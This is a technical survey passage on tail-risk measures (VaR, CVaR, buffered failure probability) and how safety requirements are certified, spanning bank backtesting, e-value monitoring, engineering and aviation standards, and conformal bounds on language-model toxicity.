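Acerbi and Székely argued in 2014 that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one, and they proposed three tests of expected shortfall, the name for CVaR in banking. Nolde and Ziegel separate the two tasks in a similar way. A traditional backtest checks whether one set of forecasts is correct, and it needs only a function of forecast and loss whose average is zero exactly when the forecast is right. For the pair of VaR and CVaR, two such functions together are enough. One is the exceedance indicator minus p, and the other is v + (L−v)₊/p − c.

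A comparative backtest checks whether a bank's own model predicts better than a standard one, and it requires a scoring rule. In the stricter version, the bank passes only if the test rejects the hypothesis that its model is no better than the standard. Nolde and Ziegel want regulators to add such tests, because a traditional backtest gives a bank no reason to improve a forecast that already passes.

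A certificate makes a claim about one system, so it can be checked with a traditional backtest even though CVaR has no scoring rule. Elicitability, the existence of such a rule, matters when an auditor has to choose between two models that predict the tail of the same system.

### Basel's split between capital and testing

Under the Basel Committee's 2019 market risk standard, a bank with an approved internal model calculates its capital from expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, but the backtest still counts VaR exceedances. Nolde and Ziegel explain that the 97.5% level was chosen because, for a normal loss, it makes expected shortfall about the same size as VaR at 99%, the earlier measure. In the backtest, up to four losses above the 99% VaR over about 250 trading days put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. The capital multiplier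 rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red. Individual trading desks lose permission to use the model after more than 12 exceedances at the 99% level or more than 30 at 97.5%.

A bank with correct forecasts leaves the green zone in about 11% of years and reaches the red zone in about 0.03%. If losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank stays in the green zone in about 44% of years.

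The larger gap is that the backtest does not measure how severe tail losses are. Capital depends on the average loss in the tail, but the backtest would give the same result if the worst losses were ten times larger and no more frequent. It therefore leaves the part of the model that distinguishes expected shortfall from VaR largely untested.

*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) still describes expected shortfall as the principal tail measure in Basel's internal-model rules as of October 2026. The Basel standard binds a bank only through national law, and countries have adopted it at different speeds.

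### Tests that run continuously

The alarm at 16 failures is valid for one count after 1,000 uses. A monitor who repeats a 5% test after every use and stops at the first bad result will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. But if the system is dangerous, waiting for the planned end keeps it in use longer. A sequential test based on e-values lets the monitor check after every use and stop early while keeping the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%.

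An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from new data, whose mean is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. It can be thought of as the payoff of a bet against the claim. To test POE ≤ 0.01, the e-value can be set to 100 if the loss exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fraction b of its current capital on each use, so each use multiplies the capital by 1 − b + b × (e-value). With b = 0.01, an exceedance multiplies the capital by 1.99, and any other use multiplies it by 0.99.

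If the claim is true, the capital does not grow on average, however the monitor chooses b from past data. By Ville's theorem, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor who raises the alarm at a capital of 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even after checking every use for years. Five exceedances in the first 40 uses bring the capital to about 22. The alarm takes roughly 130 uses if the true POE is 0.05 and roughly 800 if it is 0.02.

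Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, extended the method to expected shortfall. For a reported VaR v and a reported CVaR c, the e-value is

(L−v)₊ / (p(c−v)).

The numerator is the actual excess over VaR, and the denominator is the average excess that the two reports imply. The table compares this ratio with the e-value for VaR alone, using the running example's reports of v = 10 and c = 22 at p = 0.05.

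| Loss in one use | E-value for VaR | E-value for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,650 |

For the running example, the mean of the last column is exactly 1, as it should be for a correct report. If the worst loss is 1,000 instead of 100, that mean rises to 8.5, but the mean e-value for VaR stays at 0.4, so the VaR test is unlikely ever to detect the change. Although a tester must assume something about unseen losses to issue a CVaR certificate, a monitor can refute one using only the losses that occur, without a loss ceiling.

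*On E-Backtesting* (2026) states that earlier tests of expected shortfall often rely on restrictive model assumptions, work only for a fixed sample size, or reach their stated error rate only as the sample grows large. E-backtesting avoids all three limitations. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that losses may be dependent and may change in distribution, because the mean of each e-value given the past is all that must be at most 1.

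The method assumes that the reported VaR is correct, which Wang and Yu call a non-trivial assumption. By the minimum formula, any other value of v makes the mean e-value for a correct CVaR at least 1, and usually more. In the running example, reporting a VaR of 0 with the correct CVaR of 22 gives a mean of 1.45, so the capital can grow and trigger an alarm even though the reported CVaR is correct. An alarm therefore means at least one of the two reports is wrong. Overstating VaR is harmless if the reported gap c − v is at least as large as the true gap, but can cause false alarms if the reported gap is smaller.

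Wang and Yu show how to test CVaR without a VaR report. Counting losses above the reported CVaR is valid but misses tails that grow more severe without growing more frequent. They instead track the capital for every plausible VaR and use the lowest capital. When losses are independent and come from one distribution, the plausible VaRs range from a lower confidence bound, computed from a separate calibration sample, to the reported CVaR. They cap the capital at 40 and divide it by 1.04 to allow for a 0.1% chance that the calibration bound is wrong. They regard this version as impractical for finance, where conditions change daily, but it suits a certificate for a fixed system, because the certificate already assumes independent uses from one distribution. Their version for market data assumes that VaR follows a standard time-series model and needs a safety margin in the reported CVaR.

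In *ERCIM News*, Ruodu Wang (2026), one of the inventors of e-backtesting, describes a trial on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite index from 2005 to 2021. Forecasts of expected shortfall at 97.5% that assumed normal shocks failed within months of the 2007–2008 crisis, as did forecasts based directly on past losses. Models with fatter tails lasted longer, but evidence eventually built up against them too. A forecast set 10% above the best of these models was never rejected. The alarm levels were 2, 5 and 10, which guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 50%, 20% and 10% respectively, so the lower levels serve as early warnings.

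### Adjusting the system as losses arrive

A monitor who can change the system need not wait for an alarm. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust one setting after every use so that the average of the worst losses stays near a target c. The setting could be the strictness of a filter on a chatbot's answers. Call it sᵢ for use i, with lower values safer, and let tᵢ be the current guess of VaR. After the loss Lᵢ, the controller computes

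ℓᵢ = tᵢ + (Lᵢ − tᵢ)₊/p

and makes two updates. The outer update sets sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ − γ(ℓᵢ − c), where γ is a step size, so the system becomes stricter when ℓᵢ is above the target and looser when it is below. The inner update chooses the guess that would have made the sum of all past ℓ lowest, with a penalty that pulls it towards the middle of the loss range and matters less as data accumulate.

The outer update keeps the average of ℓ close to the target c. It lowers the setting in proportion to each excess over c, and the setting cannot keep falling because the lowest one produces the smallest possible loss. The inner update keeps the average of ℓ close to the average under the best single guess, which by the minimum formula equals the CVaR of the losses that occurred. After T uses, this CVaR is at most c plus a gap of order 1/√T. Comparable methods for the ordinary average have a gap of order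 1/T.

The guarantee holds however the losses arise, even if an adversary chooses them, but it requires losses in a known range and a fallback setting with minimal loss. Its constants are also large. With losses between 0 and 1, p = 0.15, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the theorems of Chen and colleagues allow an excess of about 0.16 after 10,000 uses, which is more than the target, and about 0.015 after a million.

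They used those values to filter toxic answers from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. The filter rejects answers that an automatic scorer rates above the current setting. The loss is the highest "human" toxicity score among the accepted answers, or 0 if there are none. The "human" scores came from a second automatic scorer. After the first 100 rounds, which they discarded, the realised CVaR settled near 0.1 whether the sampling was steady, drifted towards more toxic answers or jumped about. A fixed filter, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, rejected many more answers, which kept its CVaR far below the target.

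In the other experiment, the setting was the share of a portfolio in the S&P 500, with the rest in ten-year US Treasury bonds. The target was an average daily loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. From 1991 to 2025, the CVaR over a rolling 180-day window stayed close to the target on average and rose modestly in crises. The comparison with a fixed share is less clear, because the main text puts the fixed share's CVaR for 1991–2001 well below the target, while the appendix describes it as eventually exceeding the target. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because bonds can lose money, so holding only bonds is not a setting with minimal loss.

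### Guarantees on a sequence and on a population

Online control limits the losses in one realised sequence, but it doesn't limit the loss on the next use or the risk of the current setting, whereas a certificate limits a feature of the distribution from which future losses come. With 1,000 uses, p = 0.15 and a realised CVaR of 0.1, the worst 150 losses add up to 15. Fifteen of them could be 1, the maximum, and the rest 0, with all fifteen in the last fifteen uses. A long run of harmless uses can therefore keep the average low despite a disaster, even if all the harm falls on one group of users.

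A population certificate covers the next use if that use comes from the distribution the tester sampled. But a true certificate doesn't limit what happens in any particular stretch of use. The running example has a CVaR of 22 at p = 0.05. In 200 uses, there is about an 8% chance of three or more losses of 100, in which case the ten worst losses (the worst 5%) average at least 30.

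## Which quantity answers a safety requirement stated as a failure rate?

A requirement such as "at most one failure in a hundred uses" is a limit on the probability of exceedance (POE). The definition of failure fixes the threshold τ, and the permitted rate is p. The system complies when POE(τ) ≤ p or, in loss units, when VaR at level 1−p is at most τ. A certificate for either quantity answers the requirement directly once the parties have agreed on the confidence 1−δ, which a failure rate does not specify.

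A certificate for CVaR or bPOE at the same τ and p also proves compliance, but a system can comply without qualifying for such a certificate, as the running example does at p = 0.01 and τ = 20.

| Quantity | True value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POE at 20 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Yes |
| VaR at 0.99 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 60 | 20 | No |
| bPOE at 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | No |

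The system fails half as often as the requirement allows, but half of the worst 1% of uses have a loss of 100 and the other half have a loss of 20, for an average of 60. Making the losses of 100 rarer would not be enough to meet the CVaR limit. Because 1.5% of uses have a loss of exactly 20, every use in the worst 1% has a loss of at least 20, and the average exceeds 20 if even one use in a billion has a loss of 100. The developer would have to eliminate the losses of 100 or reduce the number of losses of 20, even though the requirement permits losses of 20.

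A buyer may have good reasons to want milder failures, but should then write that into the requirement. A CVaR bound above τ is not, on its own, evidence that a system fails too often.

### Per use, per hour and per deployment

A failure rate means little without its unit. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.001 per use means a thousand failures a day on average. This average holds even if the failures are dependent, because the expected number of failures is the sum of the failure probabilities for each use.

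Some requirements instead limit the chance of any failure during a whole deployment. If each use fails with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is at most nq by the union bound, and it is 1 − (1−q)ⁿ if the uses are independent. To keep this chance below 1% over a million independent uses, q must be at most about 10⁻⁸. By the zero-failure rule, certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 million tests without a failure. A service with a million uses a day would need to run for about ten months without a failure to show that it meets the requirement for one day.

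The same failure rate per use can produce different patterns of failure, depending on whether failures are independent. If the rate is 10⁻⁶ per use, again with a million uses a day, independent failures occur on 63% of days. If failures instead come in batches of a thousand, for instance after a faulty update, they occur on only about one day in a thousand, but there are a thousand of them on each of those days. Risk also accumulates for an individual user. At a rate of 0.0001 per use, someone who uses a service ten times a day has a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year if failures are independent.

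Structural engineers often use the return period, the expected number of time intervals until the first failure. It equals 1/POE if conditions are independent from one interval to the next and follow the same distribution, an assumption Dahl and Huseby call fairly strict but common. A structure with a 1% chance of failure each year has a return period of 100 years, but its chance of failing within 100 years is 63%.

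The reciprocal of POE is the return period for failures, but the reciprocal of bPOE also counts near-failures. In Dahl and Huseby's example of a normal loss, POE is 0.048 and bPOE is 0.121. The return period is therefore about 21 intervals, while the expected wait for a failure or a near-failure is 1/0.121, or about 8 intervals.

A bound on bPOE can also be extended to many uses. If the loss for a period of n uses is the largest single loss in it, its bPOE is at most n times the bPOE of one use, because the ramp of the largest loss cannot exceed the sum of all the ramps. The extended bound is less useful than the one for POE because it reaches 1 sooner, after 17 uses rather than 200 in the running example at τ = 20.

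### Rates in industrial and aviation safety

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial plants safe, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. For systems that rarely have to act, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges as an average probability of failure on demand. For systems that act more than once a year, the ranges are in dangerous failures per hour, as a table from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs shows. The last column of the table below applies the zero-failure rule to each level's upper limit per demand.

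| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

The per-demand and per-hour scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. With one demand a year, a failure probability of 0.1 per demand means 0.1 dangerous events a year, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour. More generally, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the maximum allowed probability of failure per demand from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of accidents. If a plant can tolerate one accident in 1,000 years and its safety system has to act once every ten years, the system may fail on one demand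 in 100, or on only one in 1,000 if it has to act every year.

People account for how severe an accident would be when they decide what accident rate is tolerable. After that, the requirement is a limit on the exceedance probability (POE) of a pass/fail loss, and CVaR would add nothing.

Engineers usually show compliance by calculation, from the failure rates of components. In the 61508 Association's worked example, three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two valves protect a pipeline from overpressure. The three subsystems have failure probabilities of 0.000236, 0.0000019 and 0.00105, which add up to 0.00129, in the SIL 2 range. A larger allowance for faults that disable several components at once raises the total to 0.00140. Also assuming that routine tests miss some hidden faults, including 15% of those in the valves, raises it to 0.00339. The hardware is the same throughout, so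 the 2.6-fold increase from the first total to the last comes entirely from the assumptions. None of these figures has a confidence level, so they are not certificates in the sense used here.

Aviation has much stricter limits. Under the airworthiness rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". Such a condition would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. In its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which may involve injuries.

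The average is the number of occurrences that engineers predict over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by those aircraft's total flight hours. In practice, engineers usually divide the probability for a typical flight by that flight's length. A failure that can happen only during landing therefore has a lower hourly rate on longer flights, even if its probability per flight is the same. If that probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour on flights of two and a half hours and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on ten-hour flights.

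The limit also applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of one accident in ten million hours for all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident. This division uses the union bound again. If every condition occurred at the limit, an aircraft type that flies 100 million hours in total would have an expected 0.1 occurrences of each condition and ten occurrences across all 100. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

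No test campaign could certify such a rate, because 95% confidence would require three billion flight hours without an occurrence, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Analysts instead combine the failure rates of parts, but the FAA doesn't consider the result sufficient. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability. In one FAA example, an active failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and is catastrophic only if a hidden fault, with probability 0.004, is already present. The combination has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per two-and-a-half-hour flight, which is within the hourly limit. The design still doesn't comply, because the probability of the hidden fault must not exceed 0.001.

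For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA also accepts development assurance, a set of controls on how engineers specify, build and check the system. When the required failure rate is low enough, developers therefore rely less on statistical certificates and more on evidence about the design.

### Limits at more than one threshold

The aviation rules take severity into account by setting a lower permitted rate for each worse class of outcome, without averaging losses. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does the same for radioactive waste repositories, but grades severity by the amount released. Under EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), the total release over the 10,000 years after disposal must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding a quantity R, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding 10R. The EPA sets R according to the type and amount of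 waste. A copy checked for updates in February 2026 has the same wording.

The EPA rule is stricter about large releases than a typical limit on a tail average. It requires a release ten times larger to be a hundred times rarer. A bound c on CVaR limits the probability of a loss above s to pc/s, so a loss ten times larger has to be only ten times rarer.

Together with a ceiling, limits at several thresholds also bound CVaR. The worst release distribution that the EPA rule allows, up to rounding at the limits, has a release at the ceiling M with probability 0.001, a release of 10R with probability 0.099 and a release of R otherwise. CVaR at p = 0.1 is therefore at most

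(0.001M + 0.099 × 10R)/0.1 = 9.9R + 0.01M.

If M is 100R, the two limits give a bound of 10.9R, compared with 100R from the first limit alone. If M is 1,000R, the two limits give 19.9R, and a third limit of one chance in 100,000 at 100R would reduce this to 11R. Each added limit makes the bound less sensitive to the ceiling M, which is often the hardest number to justify.

In the running example, suppose a buyer allows a loss above 20 in at most 1% of uses and a loss above 200 in at most 0.1%. The original system, whose worst loss is 100, meets both limits. The versions with worst losses of 1,000 and 3,780 have the same POE at 20 but exceed 200 in 0.5% of uses, so they break the second limit. The buyer can guard against severe failures by setting two maximum failure rates, without having to say how much worse a loss of 200 is than a loss of 20.

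The same runs can test both limits, and the stricter rate determines how many the tester needs. With 2,995 runs, the system passes at 95% confidence if no loss exceeds 200 and at most 20 losses exceed 20. The original system passes about 92% of the time. If the certificate requires passing both tests, the tester doesn't have to divide δ between the limits. The certificate is false only if the system breaks at least one limit, and the test for that limit passes such a system with probability at most δ.

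This approach has two drawbacks. It limits how often losses exceed the highest threshold but not how large they are, so a version with a worst loss of a million would be no worse than the one with a worst loss of 1,000. A developer could also tune the system to pass while letting losses grow between thresholds. Under the EPA rule, a design that turns releases of 2R into releases of 9R is equally acceptable. Adding thresholds narrows these gaps, but each threshold at a lower rate requires more data.

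The EPA also specifies the evidence it requires for one repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Under its *Results of performance assessments* (2006), analysts draw values for uncertain properties of the site and, for each draw, compute a curve showing the probability of exceeding each size of release. They need enough curves that, at releases of both R and 10R, the highest has at least a 0.95 probability of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves. By Wilks's formula, this takes 299 independent draws at each release size.

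The applicant must then show with at least 95% confidence that the mean curve meets the containment limits. The mean of several POEs is the POE of a mixture, so this still certifies an exceedance probability, averaged over what the analysts don't know about the site. The mean curve can meet the limits even if the curves for some draws do not. For example, if the release were certain to exceed R for 5% of the draws and had a 4% chance of doing so for the rest, the mean probability would be 8.8%, below the permitted 10%. The 95% confidence accounts only for the random sampling, not for errors in the model. The EPA asks for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance because no one can prove how a site will behave over 10,000 years.

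### Expected harm and insurance capital

A limit on expected harm, such as two injuries per million uses, bounds the mean loss. The limit is easy to convert between units because the expected harm from n uses is n times the expected harm from one, even if the uses aren't independent. But it doesn't distinguish between many small accidents and one large one. A single accident that injures 1,000 people in 500 million uses matches this limit exactly.

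Expected harm also includes losses that don't count as failures. In the running example, the mean loss is 1.6, and half of it comes from losses of 10, which a failure rate at τ = 20 doesn't count. If the requirement limits expected harm, a failure rate can't show compliance without more information about loss sizes. The mean is CVaR at p = 1, so certifying it requires a loss ceiling or an assumption about the tail.

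Insurance supervisors use different quantities to set capital requirements. The EU's Solvency II directive of 2009 sets an insurer's required capital at the 99.5% VaR of its loss of own funds over one year. This expresses a failure-rate requirement as an amount of loss, because the capital must cover the year's loss with a probability of at least 99.5%. The Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% CVaR over one year.

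For a normal loss with mean zero, the two rules require almost the same capital, 2.58 standard deviations under the EU rule and 2.67 under the Swiss one. With heavier tails the requirements diverge, to 14 and 20 for a Pareto loss with a = 2 and to 20 and 60 for the running example. If the worst loss in the example were 1,000, the EU figure would still be 20 but the Swiss one would be 510.

The Swiss rule doesn't always require more capital than the EU rule, because it averages over a larger share of outcomes. Suppose an insurer loses 100 with probability 0.0051 and nothing otherwise. The EU rule requires capital of 100, but the Swiss rule requires only 51. On its own, holding capital equal to the 99% CVaR guarantees only that the capital is insufficient in at most one year in 100. If the requirement is one in 200, the 99.5% VaR is the smallest amount of capital that meets it.

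### Should a buffered rate replace the failure rate?

Rockafellar and Royset proposed buffered failure probability as an alternative to failure probability in structural design. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, where they call a design method "certifiable" if it accounts for the size of failures or preserves convexity. Neither property is a statistical guarantee, so a design can be certifiable in their sense without having a certificate in the sense used here.

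Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that, in practice, the threshold may come from a committee or an uncertain estimate. Because POE can jump as the threshold changes, a small revision to the threshold may lead to a very different design. A limit on bPOE largely avoids this. They also suggest a CVaR limit for cases where designers agree on the required reliability but not on the exact stress at which a part fails.

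The first of the proposal's two test problems is to design a short column under uncertain loads, using the smallest cross-section that meets a limit on POE or bPOE. A change of variables makes the bPOE version convex, so the solver is guaranteed to find the best design for the given sample of loads. With sample sizes of only 1,000 or 10,000, the bPOE estimates were inaccurate, but the resulting designs still had acceptably low failure probabilities.

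For the same p, the bPOE limit led to larger columns. But over a range of p, the two methods produced nearly the same set of designs, so an engineer could get the same column from a POE limit by choosing a lower p. This is expected because the column's depth was close to its maximum in all the best designs, which left only the width to vary. A wider column reduces the loss under every combination of loads, so POE and bPOE rank the designs in the same order. The example is good evidence that bPOE makes the search easier, but it doesn't show that bPOE leads to a safer design for the same amount of material.

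The second problem concerns a cooling fin that fails if its highest temperature exceeds 0.35 on a dimensionless scale. The optimiser sets the conductivity of four sub-fins to minimise a score that combines temperature and material cost.

| p | Limit applied to | Score to minimise | Failure probability | CVaR at level 1−p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | POE | 0.709 | 0.0486 | 0.3526 |
| 0.05 | CVaR | 0.725 | 0.0195 | 0.3500 |
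| 0.001 | POE | 0.765 | 0.0010 | 0.3524 |
| 0.001 | CVaR | 0.781 | 0.00043 | 0.3500 |

The CVaR limit made the score about 2% worse and cut the failure probability by more than half. The failures it prevented were mild. Even in the designs with a POE limit, the average over the worst share p was less than 1% above the threshold. The fairest comparison would be a design with a POE limit of 0.0195. Chaudhuri and colleagues don't report one, but a rough interpolation between the two POE designs puts its score at about 0.72. If that is right, the score got worse mostly because the failure rate was lowered, which a stricter POE limit could also have done.

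Chaudhuri and colleagues object that a stricter plain limit ignores the shape of the loss distribution, whereas the margin that CVaR adds grows when the tail is heavier. They show this by widening the range of the uncertain inputs for a fixed fin design. The argument is strongest when designs with the same failure rate differ in how badly they fail, as the three versions of the running example do, but neither design problem tests that case.

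They also concede that the plain rate is simple and doesn't depend on how the engineer writes the loss. If a structure fails when its load exceeds its strength, the loss could be load minus strength, or load divided by strength minus one. Both are positive in the same cases, so they give the same POE at zero, but usually different values of bPOE.

Suppose that in 95% of cases the load is 50 and the strength is 100, and that in the other 5% the load is 20 and a defect reduces the strength to 10. The failure probability is 0.05 whether the loss is defined as load minus strength or as load divided by strength, minus 1. With the difference, the loss is 10 in failures and −50 in the other cases, so a buffer of 0.01 brings the average to zero and bPOE is 0.06. With the ratio, the loss is 1 in failures and −0.5 in the other cases, so the buffer is 0.10 and bPOE is 0.15. The same structure would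 therefore meet a bPOE limit of 0.1 under the first definition and exceed it under the second.

A regulator who wants to replace a failure rate with a buffered one therefore has to prescribe the loss function as well as the threshold. This is easy when losses have a natural unit, such as dollars or litres released. For load and strength, the loss function is a matter of choice, and a developer could pick the formula that gives the lower figure. Engineers can avoid this problem by using bPOE only to find a design and then certifying the design's POE.

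### What requirements for AI systems specify

Several requirements for AI published in 2025 specify a level of harm but no permitted rate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no minimum probability for such a risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework's safeguards depend on what a model can do, and it sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm.

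The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (July 2025) asks developers of models with systemic risk to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or a qualitative judgement. The code sets no maximum probability, and developers define their own risk tiers, mainly by model capability.

The California law and OpenAI's framework give something close to τ but no p, and the EU code gives neither. A tester could certify that a harmful event has a probability of at most 0.001 per use, but could not tell from these documents whether that is low enough. The harms they describe are also far too severe to occur in a test. Testers can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but the probability of 50 deaths also depends on what people do with those instructions, which no number of test cases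 can show.

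## What have published certificates for language models bounded?

Published certificates for language models cover toxic wording, wrong answers and missed attacks, which are much milder and more frequent than the catastrophes in California's law or OpenAI's framework. Most bound a failure rate or an average error, a few bound a quantile, and bounds on a tail average are rare. The loss is usually scored from 0 to 1, which provides the ceiling M needed to bound a tail average.

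The certificates bound different quantities, but each implies a limit on the share of responses that score above some high level, such as 0.9. If the worst share p of responses has an average score of at most c, then at most pc/0.9 of all responses score above 0.9. For example, if the worst 5% of responses average at most 0.3, at most about 1.7% of all responses score above 0.9.

### A quantile of toxicity

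Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, compared 20 candidates for a system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before each user's query. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model, answered queries from a public Anthropic dataset under each candidate, and an automatic classifier, Detoxify, scored the answers for toxicity. Using 3,500 queries and a Berk–Jones band, they bounded the VaR of the toxicity scores at level 0.925 for every candidate, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds held at once. They then chose the prompt with the highest average helpfulness among those whose bound was at most 0.05.

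The certificate bounds the share of answers scoring above 0.05 at 7.5%. It does not limit how far above 0.05 those answers score, so all 7.5% could score above 0.9. The same band would have bounded CVaR without more data, but this experiment used only the quantile.

On held-out queries, the most helpful of the 20 prompts broke the limit. Its answer at the 92.5th percentile advised a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The selected prompt stayed within the limit.

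A sample of this size can certify a much lower failure rate than 7.5%. If none of a prompt's 3,500 answers had exceeded a threshold fixed in advance, the zero-failure rule would have given an upper bound of about 0.17% on the failure rate, even with δ divided among 20 prompts.

### A tail average of toxicity

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds CVaR itself. Its method is the forerunner of the online controller described earlier, but it sets the filter once, from calibration data. For each prompt, the model generates many answers, and the filter uses an automatic score to select which ones pass. As in the online version, the loss is the highest human toxicity score among the passing answers, or 0 if none passes. The system can give the user any passing answer, because none has a human toxicity score above the loss.

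A higher cut-off lets more answers through, so the loss can only stay the same or rise. For each cut-off, the tester sorts the losses on the calibration prompts and computes the sample CVaR, which is a weighted average of the ordered losses (an L-statistic). Its error is close to normal in large samples, so adding 1.645 standard errors gives an approximate upper bound at 95% confidence. The tester takes the highest cut-off for which this bound and the bounds at all lower cut-offs are within the target.

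The bound holds even if the automatic score disagrees badly with the human score, because the tester computes the bound from human scores. Disagreement raises the cost, however, because the cut-off has to be lower and the model must generate more answers for each one that passes.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 6,000 to set the cut-off and 4,000 to test it. The targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of prompts. The table shows some of these targets as failure rates.

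| Tail share p | Target 0.15 | Target 0.25 | Target 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.3% | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.10 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

Each entry is the largest share of prompts for which a passing answer could score above 0.9. The limit of 1.7% is exact in the worst case, where 1.7% of prompts have a loss just above 0.9 and all the others have a loss of 0. A direct count could give a lower limit on a less extreme distribution. For example, if 60 of 6,000 prompts had a loss above 0.9 under a filter fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate would be about 1.2%.

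On the test prompts, the average realised CVaR was within the target for every version of the method. However, the plots only give averages over at most 15 random splits of the data, which can't show whether individual splits miss the target more than 5% of the time.

The normal approximation also holds only as the sample grows, so the L-statistic version is not a certificate in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues therefore include versions based on the DKW and Berk–Jones bands, which are valid at any sample size for continuous losses. These versions are more conservative and need more generated answers. With 6,000 prompts and a ceiling of 1, the DKW bound on the average over the worst 10% is at least 0.158 even if every loss in the sample is 0, so it cannot certify the target of 0.15 for any filter.

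When no answer to a prompt passes, the system refuses and the prompt gets a loss of 0, so frequent refusals can lower the CVaR. If the system answers only half of all prompts, a failure rate of 1.7% over all prompts could be 3.3% over the answered ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest generating answers during deployment until one passes. That changes the system, because the calibration assigned a loss of 0 to any prompt for which none of a limited set of candidates passed. A developer who wants to keep sampling would need to calibrate that procedure separately.

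Outside language, *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026) works with tails as small as 5% and tests image classifiers and other vision systems. One experiment uses 1,000 calibration images, and the targets tried include 0.1. A bound of 0.1 on the average loss over the worst 5% of cases would limit losses above 0.9 to about 0.6% of cases. However, the paper's proof assumes an idealised procedure in which each calibration loss's position in the true distribution is known. The software uses random draws in place of those positions, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the computed bounds. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also extends an existing method from average losses to CVaR, and mentions language-model alignment as a future application.

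### How much a system must refuse

A filter can lower the error rate among the answers it releases, but only by withholding others. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum it must withhold. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, and α the limit on the average loss of released answers. Suppose the system withholds a share a. The released answers average at most α and the withheld ones at most M, so

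μ ≤ (1−a)α + aM, and therefore a ≥ (μ−α)/(M−α).

For example, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.24 when it extracted names from news text. To reduce this to 0.10 with M = 1, it must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 0.42 must withhold at least 35.6%. A better inequality or a larger sample cannot change these figures, so Kotte presents the formula as an impossibility result, while calling the algebra elementary. A filter can reach the minimum only if it picks out the worst outputs, which real confidence scores do imperfectly.

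Kotte also suggests estimating M by auditing held-out data, but the largest observed loss is not a proven upper bound. Setting M too low overstates the required share of refusals. The reported tables use M = 1, which avoids this problem.

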